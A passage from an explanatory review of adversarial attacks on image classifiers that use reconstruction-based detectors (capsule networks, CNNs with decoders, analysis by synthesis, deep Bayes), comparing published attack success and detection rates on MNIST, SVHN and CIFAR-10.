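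A lower budget can't easily explain the Fashion-MNIST rows, because it should probably have changed the capsule network's undetected rate too, and that rate stayed the same. The two CNNs may have ended up with different decoders after retraining, but neither paper reports the measurements needed to settle this. The original 0% on MNIST shouldn't be taken as a stable property of the method, since a similar network missed a third of the attacks.

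### Black-box attacks

Qin and colleagues published black-box figures only for MNIST. None of the PGD images that they made on substitutes of the same architecture both fooled a target network and passed its detector. However, few of them fooled a network at all:

| Black-box PGD on MNIST | Capsule network | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, success rate | 1.5% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Untargeted, success rate | 8.5% | 32.6% | 27.6% |

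According to the published text, the two CNNs have a higher undetected rate, but the rate for these attacks is 0.0% for all three networks. The first version by Qin and colleagues used "success rate" instead, which fits the figures.

The low success rates of attacks on the capsule network may partly depend on the choice of substitute. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Gu and colleagues, PGD images made on one capsule network fooled another 46% of the time, while images made on ResNet18, an ordinary CNN, fooled it 98% of the time. Their capsule networks used ResNet18 as a first stage, which probably accounts for much of the difference, and the experiment didn't include a detector. Still, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can try several kinds of substitute.

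### Corrupted digits

Images can also be corrupted without an attacker. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) defines 31 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, with their strength set so that people can still read the digits. Qin and colleagues tested 17 of these corruptions. The error rate below is the share of corrupted images that the network mislabelled, and the second figure is the share that it mislabelled and did not flag.

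| Corruption | Capsule network | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 0.0 |
| Fog | 83.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 0.5 | 65.6 / 0.1 |
| Inverted pixels | 91.0 / 0.0 | 78.1 / 0.0 | 88.1 / 0.0 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.0 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 49.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 11.3 / 0.8 | 11.1 / 1.1 | 12.2 / 2.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3 / 4.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 |
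| Rotation | 6.5 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 1.6 | 6.5 / 3.4 |

The capsule network's detector caught practically all the errors caused by noise, fog and inverted pixels, and nearly all those caused by frost, zigzags and lines drawn across the digit. It missed about 40% of the errors caused by blur and about a third of those caused by rotation.

The corruptions the detector caught add light where a digit image has none, or replace the black background. A decoder trained on clean digits can't draw fog or a zigzag, so the reconstruction error is large whatever the label. A blurred or rotated digit still consists of smooth strokes on black. The pose vector can represent slant, and reconstructions tend to be a little blurry anyway. The corruptions that pass are therefore mostly those that produce another picture the decoder can draw. Some of these pictures may also look more like the wrong digit, and the decoder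 would then be expected to match them closely.

Reduced contrast is different because it shrinks the distances between images. In the four-pixel example from the previous section, a clear A, (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), has an error of 1.27 under label B. If its brightness falls to a fifth, it becomes (0.18, 0.18, 0, 0). The decoder for B can then draw an entirely black image, and the error is only 0.25. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the detector accepts the wrong label.

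Something similar probably happened in the two CNNs. Their decoders must have produced images close to the faint inputs, since so many passed. Conditioning on the label helped here too, but CNN+CR still missed nearly half of its errors. The capsule network mislabelled even more of the faint digits but flagged all its errors. Qin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

One limit of these results is that the undetected rate counts only mislabelled images, so a detector that flagged every corrupted image would score a perfect 0.0. The capsule network labelled 88% of the noisy digits correctly, and Qin and colleagues don't report how many of those the detector flagged. If it flagged most of them, the test would be good at detecting unusual images but poor at identifying which labels are wrong.

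The other is the choice of corruptions. Only seven of the 17 belong to the set of 15 that Mu and Gilmer finally recommended. The missing eight include motion blur and changes of size, which resemble the corruptions that passed most often. They also include shifting the digit sideways or up and down, which cut the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's plain CNN to 56%.

Detecting an error also doesn't supply the correct label. In Mu and Gilmer's tests, a capsule network classified 16% of the foggy digits correctly, while the plain CNN classified 92% correctly. Flagging foggy images is safer than silently mislabeling them, but an ordinary classifier without a detector would have got most of them right.

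### Three checks together

Qin and colleagues later combined the error threshold with the local best and cycle-consistency checks in a larger capsule network with background capsules. They tested it with targeted attacks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The undetected rate for white-box PGD was below 10% on SVHN and about 22% on CIFAR-10.

The SVHN figure is far better than the earlier capsule network's 46%, but the conditions also changed. The new network labelled 96.5% of clean images correctly, up from 89.3%, and the PGD budget fell from 0.1 to 16/255, or about 0.063. Comparing detection methods on the new network alone is more informative. The three checks together always missed fewer attacks than the threshold alone at the same false positive rate, and the cycle check was the most effective single check against PGD at low false positive rates.

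On CIFAR-10, PGD gave only 49.3% of the images the target label, so the 22% of attacked images that went undetected means roughly 45% of the successful attacks passed all three checks. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 78.0% of images, but only 4.6% of all attacked images passed undetected, at a false positive rate of 5%.

PGD was therefore the hardest standard attack to detect, the reverse of the earlier results. The cycle check probably explains this. A Carlini-Wagner image differs very little from the original and is only just past the classifier's boundary. The decoder easily loses such a small change when it redraws the image, so the classifier gives the reconstruction the original image's label and the check detects the mismatch. A PGD image is usually further past the boundary, and more of the change may survive the redrawing.

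Black-box attacks again did worse. On SVHN, PGD's success rate fell from 96.0% to 28.7% and Carlini-Wagner's from 97.6% to 1.7%. On CIFAR-10, no black-box attack, including a detector-aware one, had an undetected rate above about 13%.

Two rival detectors, one using a statistical test and the other a trained classifier, missed at most 0.1% of standard Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.6% for the three checks. But both failed almost completely against attackers who took them into account.

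## Attacks that keep the reconstruction plausible

The attacks in the previous section were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that gets the wrong label and has a small reconstruction error. The decoder is a neural network like the classifier, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the error and adjust the pixels to reduce it.

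Frosst and colleagues built the first attack of this kind in 2018, in the same paper as the detector. Like BIM, their R-BIM takes repeated small steps that raise the probability of the target class, but its steps also lower the reconstruction error. R-BIM evaded the detector but changed the label much less often than BIM did. On the capsule network, it often couldn't produce the target label when the reconstruction error was weighted heavily enough to avoid detection. Qin and colleagues then built a stronger version, R-PGD, based on PGD.

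### The two-stage attack

R-PGD repeats two updates to the perturbation δ. In the untargeted version, the first update raises the classifier's loss on the correct label y:

δ ← clip_ε(δ + c · β · sign(∇ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y))).

The second lowers the reconstruction error under the label that the network now predicts:

δ ← clip_ε(δ − c · (1 − β) · sign(∇‖r(v_f(x+δ)) − (x + δ)‖)).

Here c is the step size, and clip_ε cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each step goes toward changing the label and how much toward making the image easier to reconstruct. At β = 1 the second update disappears and the attack is ordinary PGD. At β = 0 the attack only makes the image easier to reconstruct.

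The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so β controls how far the pixels move in each update. These experiments set c to 0.01, so at β = 0.5 each update moves a pixel by 0.005. The pixel ends up 0.01 darker if both updates darken it, and unchanged if one darkens it and the other brightens it. At β = 0.75, when the two updates push in opposite directions, the pixel moves in the direction of the classification update, but only by 0.005.

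Qin and colleagues also tried adding the two aims together in a single loss, and found the two-stage version stronger. They don't say why, but one likely reason is that in a combined loss, the term with the larger gradients determines the sign of the update for almost every pixel, whereas separate updates give each aim its own steps to change the image.

In a targeted attack, the first update pushes the image towards the target label, and the second uses the target's capsule from the start. In an untargeted attack, the network predicts the correct class until the label changes, so until then the second update makes the image a better example of its true class and works against the first. An untargeted attacker could avoid this by running the targeted attack on each of the nine wrong classes and keeping any image that passes.

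### What an ideal decoder would demand

The four-pixel example shows how much an attacker would have to change if the decoder worked perfectly. The original image is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), a slightly noisy A, and the threshold is 0.3. The decoder for B can light only the right-hand pixels, so any brightness on the left counts as error under label B. If both left pixels have brightness a and the right pixels match the reconstruction, the error is √(2a²). This is below 0.3 only when a is below about 0.21, so the attacker would have to darken both left pixels by roughly 0.7.

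| Budget ε | Darkest possible left pixels | Smallest error under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

With this decoder, an attack with a budget of 0.1 or 0.3 fails however faulty the classifier is, because the attacker can make the classifier predict B but can't make the image fit that label.

Even the successful image in the last row, (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), isn't a convincing B. Its left pair is still brighter than its right, and its error under A is only 0.14. The attacker has erased most of the A without adding anything in its place, and the decoder for B matches the result by producing a nearly blank image. The local best check would flag this image, because A fits it better than B. To pass that check, the attacker has to make the right pair brighter than the left, as in (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3), where the error is 0.42 under A and 0.28 under B.

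Real decoders are less strict. Suppose the decoder for B has learned to light the left pixels too, up to a brightness of 0.6. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 darkens those pixels from 0.9 to 0.8. The decoder outputs (0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), and the error is 0.28, so the image passes even though a person would still call it an A.

An attack can therefore lower the error by changing the image until it fits the wrong label, or by finding a code that makes the decoder reconstruct the original image under the wrong label. Both produce the same small error, so somebody has to look at the image to tell which has happened.

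The second update of R-PGD can reduce the reconstruction error in two ways. It can move every pixel towards the reconstruction, which would reduce the error fastest if the reconstruction stayed fixed. With a decoder that draws a clear 0 for the label "0", this would add a faint 0 to the image. Because the gradient also passes through the decoder, the update can equally change pixels in ways that pull the reconstruction towards the original picture.

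### How often R-PGD gets through

Qin and colleagues tuned β separately for each network and dataset to get the highest undetected rate. They used the same budgets and false positive rate as for their standard attacks. The results below are for targeted white-box attacks. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that pass the detector (the undetected rate divided by the success rate).

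| Dataset and network | Success rate | Undetected rate | Share of successes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, capsule network | 50.7% | 33.7% | 66% |
| MNIST, CNN+CR | 98.6% | 68.1% | 69% |
| MNIST, CNN+R | 95.5% | 71.2% | 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, capsule network | 53.7% | 29.8% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN+CR | 78.1% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN+R | 94.6% | 88.4% | 93% |
| SVHN, capsule network | 82.0% | 79.2% | 97% |
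| SVHN, CNN+CR | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99% |
| SVHN, CNN+R | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

For CNN+CR on Fashion-MNIST, the paper's main table gives 89.8% and 84.4%, while its appendix gives 78.1% and 72.0%. The main table's figures are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the appendix's figures for untargeted R-BIM on the same network.

On MNIST, all three detectors had caught every standard PGD attack, but each now missed at least a third of all attacked images. The capsule network's undetected rate was about half that of CNN+CR because its classifier gave the target label to only half the images. The two detectors performed almost equally well, each catching about a third of the successful attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network's detector was better, flagging 45% of successful attacks compared with 8% for CNN+CR.

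On SVHN, the capsule network's detector flagged only 3% of successful attacks, while it mistakenly flagged 5% of clean images.

Qin and colleagues emphasise that attacks succeed less often when they are also designed to evade the detector. For the capsule network, the targeted results support this on MNIST, where the success rate fell from 86% with PGD to 50.7% with R-PGD. The rate barely fell on Fashion-MNIST (from 55% to 53.7%) and SVHN (from 84% to 82.0%).

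R-PGD isn't always the strongest attack. On SVHN, targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which aren't designed to evade the detector, passed the capsule network undetected 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for R-PGD. An attack that combined the small changes of Carlini-Wagner with a reconstruction term might do better than both, so the published rates may not be the highest an attacker could achieve.

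The untargeted results give another reason to think so. R-PGD's undetected rates on the capsule network were 37.9% on MNIST, 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.5% on SVHN. The MNIST rate is barely above the 33.7% for targeted attacks with randomly chosen targets. An attacker who can choose the easiest wrong class should do much better than one given a random target, so the untargeted attack probably missed many images that would have gone undetected.

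Conditioning the reconstruction on the label usually helped against targeted attacks. CNN+CR had a lower undetected rate than CNN+R on all three datasets. Qin and colleagues compared three capsule networks on CIFAR-10, and the one whose decoder received every capsule without masking had the worst detection. Against untargeted attacks on MNIST, however, CNN+CR did worse, missing 87.7% of attacks compared with 70.5% for CNN+R.

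R-PGD was much less effective when the attacker had no access to the model's weights. In black-box tests on MNIST, the capsule network missed 1.0% of targeted and 2.4% of untargeted attacks. CNN+CR missed 11.0% and 24.9%, and CNN+R missed 4.8% and 8.9%. R-PGD still improved on standard black-box PGD, which never went undetected.

R-PGD also fooled the target network more often than standard PGD in five of the six black-box comparisons. In targeted attacks on CNN+CR, for example, the success rate rose from 7.8% to 18.3%. This may be because changes that make an image look more like the target class depend less on one network's quirks, so they affect other networks too.

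### Gradients hidden by routing

Routing may account for part of the capsule network classifier's resistance to attack. It recalculates its weights over several rounds, and an ordinary gradient attack has to backpropagate through all of them. Gu and colleagues suspect that the resulting gradients are a poor guide to which pixels matter.

Their vote attack skips these rounds. For each class, it averages the smaller capsules' predictions, or votes, applies the squashing function to the average, and uses the length of the resulting vector as the class's score. PGD then follows the gradient of that score. The complete network, including its routing, still classifies the finished image, so the attack succeeds only if the image fools that network.

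On CIFAR-10, a capsule network had 17.3% accuracy under standard PGD and 4.8% under the vote attack. On SVHN, the accuracies were 34.8% and 8.1%. The vote attack's greater strength is good evidence that routing had hidden useful gradients, because an attack that ignores part of the network would normally be weaker than one that uses all of it. However, it doesn't prove how routing hid them.

The shortcut works less well when it averages the losses of the individual votes instead of the votes themselves. When Gu and colleagues tried this, the CIFAR-10 network kept 43.3% accuracy. They explain that a few very strong votes dominated the gradient.

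They next used the vote attack inside the two-stage reconstructive attack. The table compares untargeted attacks on capsule networks. Each cell gives the success rate and then the undetected rate, in percent.

| Dataset | R-PGD, Qin and colleagues | Same method, Gu and colleagues | With votes, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.1 / 37.9 | 77.2 / 57.8 | 93.4 / 67.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.9 / 75.5 | 89.7 / 78.2 | 95.6 / 86.1 |
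| SVHN | 98.9 / 97.5 | 97.8 / 94.7 | 100 / 96.8 |

The two groups got similar results for the reconstructive attack without votes on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. On MNIST, the rebuilt detector missed far more attacks than the original (57.8% compared with 37.9%), and the vote attack raised the rebuilt detector's miss rate to 67.1%.

On Fashion-MNIST, attacking the votes raised the undetected rate from 78.2% to 86.1%, mostly because the attacks fooled the classifier more often. The share of successful attacks that passed the detector rose only from 87% to 90%, and on MNIST it fell from 75% to 72%. Routing had made the classifier look harder to fool than it was, and the attacks' low success rate had kept the undetected rate down.

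On Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network also lost its lead once the reconstructive attack used votes, missing 86.1% of attacks compared with 81.2% for Gu and colleagues' CNN+CR. They thought even stronger attacks were likely to be possible and warned against calling capsule networks more robust than ordinary networks.

### Attacking three checks at once

The detector in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* adds the local best and cycle-consistency checks to the error threshold, so an attacker has more conditions to meet. Its designers tested it with CC-PGD. The first stage is the same as in R-PGD, and the second minimises a sum of three terms:

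ℓ_r(x′) = α₁ · ‖r(v_f(x′)) − x′‖ − α₂ · (mean error of the other capsules) + α₃ · ℓ_net(f(r(v_f(x′))), f(x′)).

The first term targets the threshold, the second targets the local best check by raising the errors under the other labels, and the third targets the cycle check.

The designers found the attack strongest with weights of 1, 0 and 20, which leaves out the second term. They suggest that the first two terms conflict. All the reconstructions share the background capsules, so a change that makes the other reconstructions worse tends to make the predicted one worse too. Against CC-PGD, the local best check caught more attacks than the cycle check, which had been the most effective against standard attacks.

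A better second term might have changed this. The local best check depends on the lowest of the other errors, but CC-PGD used their mean, so it could keep raising errors that were already high. A term that acted only on the lowest of the other errors, and only while it was below the predicted label's error, would match the check more exactly.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, CC-PGD produced the target label in 46.8% of images, and 28.9% of all attacked images passed undetected. About 62% of the successful attacks therefore passed all three checks, compared with roughly 45% for standard PGD. The success rate fell more on SVHN, from 96.0% with PGD to 69.0% with CC-PGD.

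On CIFAR-10, detector-aware attacks went undetected 28.9% of the time against the capsule network, compared with 97.8% and 98.4% for the two rival detectors. Much of this difference comes from the classifier. The attacks on the rivals succeeded almost every time, but CC-PGD fooled the capsule network on only 46.8% of images, so the undetected rate could not have been higher than that even without a detector.

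That low success rate may overstate the defence's robustness. Gu and colleagues ran targeted PGD with the same budget on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded on nearly every image against ResNet18 and on 66% against their own capsule network. Attacking the capsule network's votes instead raised the 66% to 75%. The network in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* used only one round of routing, in which all votes normally carry equal weight, so attacking its votes would probably add little. But parts of a network other than routing can also hide gradients.

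The designers checked their attack and found that its success rate had almost levelled off after 200 steps and reached 100% once the budget exceeded 50/255. These results make a simple mistake in the attack unlikely. They don't rule out misleading gradients, because an attack that follows misleading gradients also stops improving after a while.

### Similar classes are easier targets

A detector based on distance should make it harder to get a bag classified as a pullover than a shirt classified as a T-shirt. Qin and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST by running targeted R-PGD from every class to every other class, with perturbations limited to 25/255, or about 0.1. On the capsule network, the success rate varied greatly between pairs and was much higher for classes that look alike. The two CNNs showed no such pattern.

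Frosst and colleagues had already found a more extreme case with R-BIM. When they attacked Fashion-MNIST images with trousers as the target class, they found no shoe that the capsule network then labelled as trousers. Successful attacks on the capsule network made the images resemble trousers, but successful attacks on the two CNNs did not.

This is useful behaviour even if the overall success rate stays high, because a system that confuses only similar things makes fewer serious mistakes. How useful it is depends on which mistakes matter, since two medicine bottles or road signs can look alike and mean very different things.

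The contrast of an image also limits what an attacker can do to it. With a budget of ε, an attacker can brighten one pixel by ε and darken its neighbour by ε, which changes the difference between them by 2ε. An MNIST digit is white on black, a difference of nearly 1. A budget of 0.3 can reduce this only to about 0.4, so the original strokes remain visible. House numbers in SVHN are often much fainter. With a budget of 16/255, an attacker can completely remove a digit that differs from the wall by less than about 0.125, and can draw a new one that is equally faint.

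Gu and colleagues saw something consistent with this when they attacked SVHN digits with "0" as the target and a budget of 12/255. Some images turned into zeros to the human eye, while others did not, such as those with a big digit or thin strokes. Images from the vote attack looked no different from those from the ordinary attack, so the vote attack's greater strength did not come from altering the pictures more visibly.

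### Deflected attacks

If an attacked image looks like a 0, it is hard to say that the network is wrong to label it "0". Frosst and colleagues made this argument in 2018 after looking at SVHN images produced by R-BIM. The detector had missed many of them, but several of those it missed now looked like zeros, and they concluded that these were no longer adversarial. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* calls an attack "deflected" if the resulting image looks to people like the target class.

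The 2018 pictures are weak evidence for this because the attack could change the images so much. It took 100 steps of 0.01, and in the paper's tests with BIM, the limit on how much each pixel could change grew with the number of steps. If the same rule applied to R-BIM, each pixel could change by up to 1, the full range from black to white, which is enough to draw a 0 over any image.

Qin and colleagues used a tighter budget of 25/255 and showed a random sample of successful, undetected R-PGD attacks on SVHN with "0" as the target. Many of the attacks on the capsule network resembled zeros, while those on the CNNs rarely did. They argue that a detector that accepts such images is working correctly, and that the capsule network relies on features closer to the ones people use.

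#### The SVHN human study

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* tested the claim on people who did not know the purpose of the study. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled 1,500 images, with five people labelling each one. They chose a digit from 0 to 9, had no time limit, and labelled the digit nearest the centre if an image contained several. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255.

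Some of the images were clean, some were PGD and CC-PGD attacks that had fooled the capsule network and passed all three checks, and the rest were successful PGD attacks on an ordinary CNN with nearly the same architecture. The attacks on the capsule network were made either with access to its weights (white-box) or without it (black-box). People gave the target label to 69.7% of the black-box attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3% of those on the CNN. White-box attacks on the capsule network produced fewer deflected images than black-box attacks did.

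The large difference between 69.7% and 14.3% shows that many of the supposed failures on SVHN are images that people also read as the target digit. Three features of the study make it hard to estimate how many.

The percentages count only images that all five people labeled the same way. This leaves out the images that people found confusing, which are probably common among half-altered digits. For example, if the five people agreed on only half of the black-box images, the deflected ones would be about 35% of the total.

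The way images were selected also favours deflection in the black-box group. Images were kept only if they fooled a network other than the one used to make them and then passed that network's detector. An image that really looks like an 8 will do both easily, while one that exploits a quirk of the first network usually won't. This would explain why deflection was less common among white-box attacks, which didn't have to fool a second network.

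The CNN images came only from PGD and did not have to pass a detector, whereas the capsule images included CC-PGD attacks and had passed three checks. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two sets comes from the capsules, the reconstruction term in the attack, or the selection by the detector. A CNN with its own decoder, attacked and filtered in the same way, would have been a better control. The random sample from Qin and colleagues is closer to this control because it shows undetected R-PGD attacks on all three networks, but nobody outside the research team labelled those images.

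#### CIFAR-10

The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10. The designers of the three-check detector showed one deflected image for each class, in which the original object had taken on features typical of the target class. They picked these examples by hand and used a budget of 25/255, about three times the 8/255 of their main experiment. Even so, they reported that attacked images in general did not reliably resemble the target class, though people would find them much harder to identify than clean ones.

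A few strokes can turn a faint digit into another digit, but turning a ship into a deer means changing its outline, texture and background together. Deflection therefore can't account for the 28.9% of CIFAR-10 attacks that passed undetected. Most of them probably worked by getting the decoder to produce something close to the original picture under the wrong label.

#### The detector, the budget or neither

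Whether a deflected image counts as a failure depends on the detector's purpose. Its test compares an image with a label, so if people agree that the image shows an 8 and the network labels it "8", the detector is correct to accept it. By this standard, a missed attack is an error only when the image still looks like its original class. For example, if 20 of every 100 attacked images pass undetected and people read 14 of those as the target class, the detector has failed on 6.

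Researchers set a budget, a limit on the size of the perturbation, so that they can assume the correct label hasn't changed without asking people about every image. Deflected images break this assumption. Researchers can either lower the budget or have people label the attacked images before counting them as successes. A single budget for a whole dataset is crude in any case, since a perturbation of 16/255 can erase a faint house number while barely marking a bold one.

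An operator may still have reason to worry about these attacks. For example, a delivery company might use software to read house numbers from photographs, and an attacker might alter a file so that a 2 becomes an 8. The parcel would go to the wrong house whether or not a person would also read the altered number as an 8. Comparing the image with its label can't reveal the alteration, because the two agree. A genuine photograph of an 8, substituted for the original file, would also pass. To guard against such changes, the company would need something other than this comparison, such as a digital signature added by the camera or a second photograph of the same door.

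Deflection takes away one advantage of an adversarial example by forcing the attacker to change the image visibly. A deflected 2 looks wrong to anyone who knows that the house is number 2. This is a real gain when someone reviews the images and knows what they should show, but in a fully automatic system nobody would notice the change.

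## Classifiers that reconstruct the input under every class

In the detectors described so far, a classifier chooses the label and a decoder then checks it. A generative classifier can instead choose the label by reconstructing the image under every class and picking the class with the lowest reconstruction error. The local best check makes the same comparison, but only uses it to flag the input.

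### From reconstruction error to probability

Bayes' rule needs p(x|y), the probability of image x among images of class y. A decoder can supply it if we make an assumption about how real images differ from reconstructed ones. Let G_y(z) be the image that the decoder for class y draws from a code z. Suppose that a real image is such a drawing plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of its n pixels. Then

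log p(x|y, z) = −‖x − G_y(z)‖² / (2σ²) − (n/2) log(2πσ²).

The last term is the same for every class, so a smaller squared error means a higher likelihood.

The code is unknown, so p(x|y) has to average over all possible codes, weighted by how common each one is. Computing this average exactly is too expensive. Variational autoencoders use a lower bound instead:

log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|y, z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

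Here q is the range of codes proposed for the image, E averages over q, and p(z) describes how common each code is in general, usually a standard Gaussian. The KL divergence measures how far q departs from p(z). If q is a narrow Gaussian of fixed width around a single code z, the bound is roughly

−‖x − G_y(z)‖² / (2σ²) − ½‖z‖² + constant.

The second term penalizes unusual codes. Adding log p(y) and picking the class with the highest total approximates Bayesian classification. It isn't exact because the bound may be looser for some classes than for others, and because the differences between real images and their reconstructions aren't independent pixel noise.

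In the four-pixel example, the attack that fooled the faulty classifier does not fool this one. The altered image (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has a squared error of 0.08 under A and 1.28 under B. If σ = 0.3 and the classes and codes are equally common, the log-likelihoods differ by 1.20 / 0.18 ≈ 6.7, which makes A nearly 800 times as probable as B.

The penalty matters when a decoder can copy images that don't belong to its class. Suppose the decoder for B could reproduce this image perfectly, but only from a code of length 5, while the decoder for A uses a code of length 1. The penalty is 12.5 for B and 0.5 for A, so the classifier still chooses A by a wide margin. The penalty doesn't help if the wrong class's decoder can copy the image from a code of ordinary length.

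### The best class can still fit badly

An image can fit even its most probable class poorly, as the odd cat picture in the background section does. The four-pixel image (1, 0, 0, 0.5), for example, looks like neither A nor B. Its squared error is 0.75 under A and 1.125 under B, so with σ = 0.3 the classifier outputs A with 89% confidence. But its reconstruction error under A is 0.87, almost three times the detection threshold of 0.3.

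A robust classifier always returns a label and is meant to return the right one even when the image has been attacked, while a detector is meant to withhold labels that are probably wrong. Reconstructing the input under every class can serve both purposes, but a method that does one well may not do the other well.

### Analysis by synthesis

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) trains one variational autoencoder for each digit. Its method, analysis by synthesis, uses the encoders only in training, because an encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool. To classify an image, the method searches for the best code for each class by trying 8,000 random codes and improving the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. For ten classes, that makes 80,000 random codes and 500 gradient steps per image.

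The method also changes the softmax so that images unlike any digit get low confidence:

p(y|x) = (exp(α·ℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α·ℓ_c) + η),

where ℓ_y is the score of class y, α is a scale factor and η is a small positive constant. If an image fits every class badly, all the exponentials are tiny compared with η, and each of the ten classes gets a probability of about 10%. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and adjusting it to raise the confidence in "1". Ordinary networks gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but analysis by synthesis did not.

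#### A bound on how far an attack must go

Because the score depends on distances, it is possible to estimate how large a perturbation must be to change the label. Leave out the code penalty, and suppose an image is at a distance e from its best drawing under the true class and d from the closest drawing under any other class. A perturbation of l2 size ε can raise e by at most ε and lower d by at most ε. The label therefore can't change as long as

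ε < (d − e) / 2.

For the original four-pixel image, e is 0.14 and d is 1.27, so no perturbation smaller than about 0.57 can change its label.

Schott and colleagues derived a version of the bound that includes the penalty. It averaged 0.690 over the MNIST test images, compared with 0.48 for an earlier defence. The 0.690 is an estimate, because the search may not find the best drawing under every class. If it misses a closer drawing under a wrong class, the true bound is smaller.

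#### Results on MNIST

The table shows how many images each model still classified correctly when Schott and colleagues combined all their attacks. In the last column, the attacker could change up to 12 pixels by any amount. Mądry and colleagues had used adversarial training, meaning they trained their network on images altered by PGD.

| Model | Clean images | l2 budget 1.5 | l-infinity budget 0.3 | 12 pixels |
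|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Analysis by synthesis did much better than the other models against l2 attacks but failed against l-infinity attacks. An l-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an l2 change of up to 8.4 on MNIST, whereas the median l2 change needed to fool this classifier was only 2.3.

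Rounding the pixels raised accuracy under l-infinity attacks from 8% to 77%, but much of the gain comes from using MNIST. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5. An ordinary CNN with rounded inputs still had 64% accuracy under attack.

Many of the images that fooled analysis by synthesis looked like a mixture of the original digit and the wrongly predicted one. They resemble the deflected attacks on capsule networks.

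Schott and colleagues couldn't compute gradients through the classifier because it searches over codes, and they acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They therefore used several attacks that don't need its gradients, including one designed for this model that moves the image 1% of the way towards its best reconstruction under a wrong class at each step. Scaling up was a bigger problem, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

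### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues replaced the search with sampling. In their classifier, deep Bayes, an encoder takes the image and a candidate label and generates ten random codes. The classifier averages the probabilities of the image and label under these codes, after correcting for how likely the encoder was to generate each code. With ten classes, each image requires 100 codes.

In some of the designs they compared, the decoder receives both the label and the code. In GBZ, the design that generally resisted attacks best, the decoder receives only the code, and another network predicts the label from the same code. The candidate label can therefore affect GBZ's reconstruction only through the codes that the encoder proposes.

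#### Marginal and logit detection

Deep Bayes can flag an image with either of two likelihood rules:

- Marginal detection flags x if −log p(x) is above a threshold.
- Logit detection flags x if −log p(x, f(x)) is above a threshold for the predicted class f(x).

Like MagNet, marginal detection does not use the label. Logit detection is the label-based rule from the background section. A third rule, divergence detection, uses the class probabilities.

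The two likelihood rules are nearly equivalent when the same model also chooses the label. p(x) is the sum of p(x, y) over all classes, and f(x) is the class with the largest share. With ten classes, p(x) can be at most ten times p(x, f(x)), so their logarithms differ by at most 2.3. With σ = 0.3, an increase of just 0.41 in the squared error over the whole image lowers the log-likelihood by the same amount. Conditioning on the label therefore adds little here apart from separate thresholds for each class. It matters much more when the label comes from a classifier that hasn't compared the reconstructions.

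#### Results and the designers' own attack

On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.3 cut GBZ's accuracy to about 30% and the other generative designs' accuracy to below 10%. The likelihood rules detected the successful attacks well at that budget.

The next test used only two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.1, GBZ was 66% accurate and the other generative designs were 22% to 26% accurate. Both likelihood rules failed to detect attacks of this size, even though people could see the distortion. Li and colleagues suspected that pixel distance works poorly for natural images. On all ten classes, two of their designs classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. They raised accuracy to about 90% by modelling the internal features of VGG16, an existing discriminative classifier, instead of pixels.

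They also designed an attack on the classifier and the detector together, with a weight λ that sets how strongly the attack tries to evade the detector. The results below are for GBZ with logit detection on MNIST, at a budget of 0.2. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| λ | Still labelled correctly | Flagged among successful attacks | Undetected, of all attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
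| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the attack couldn't defeat the classifier and the detector at once, because evading the detector made it worse at fooling the classifier. That trade-off is real, but the undetected rate still rose from 6% to 22% at the best setting. The same kind of attack did better on images of aeroplanes and frogs, where about 70% of attacked images passed undetected for one of the generative designs.

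### How deep Bayes failed

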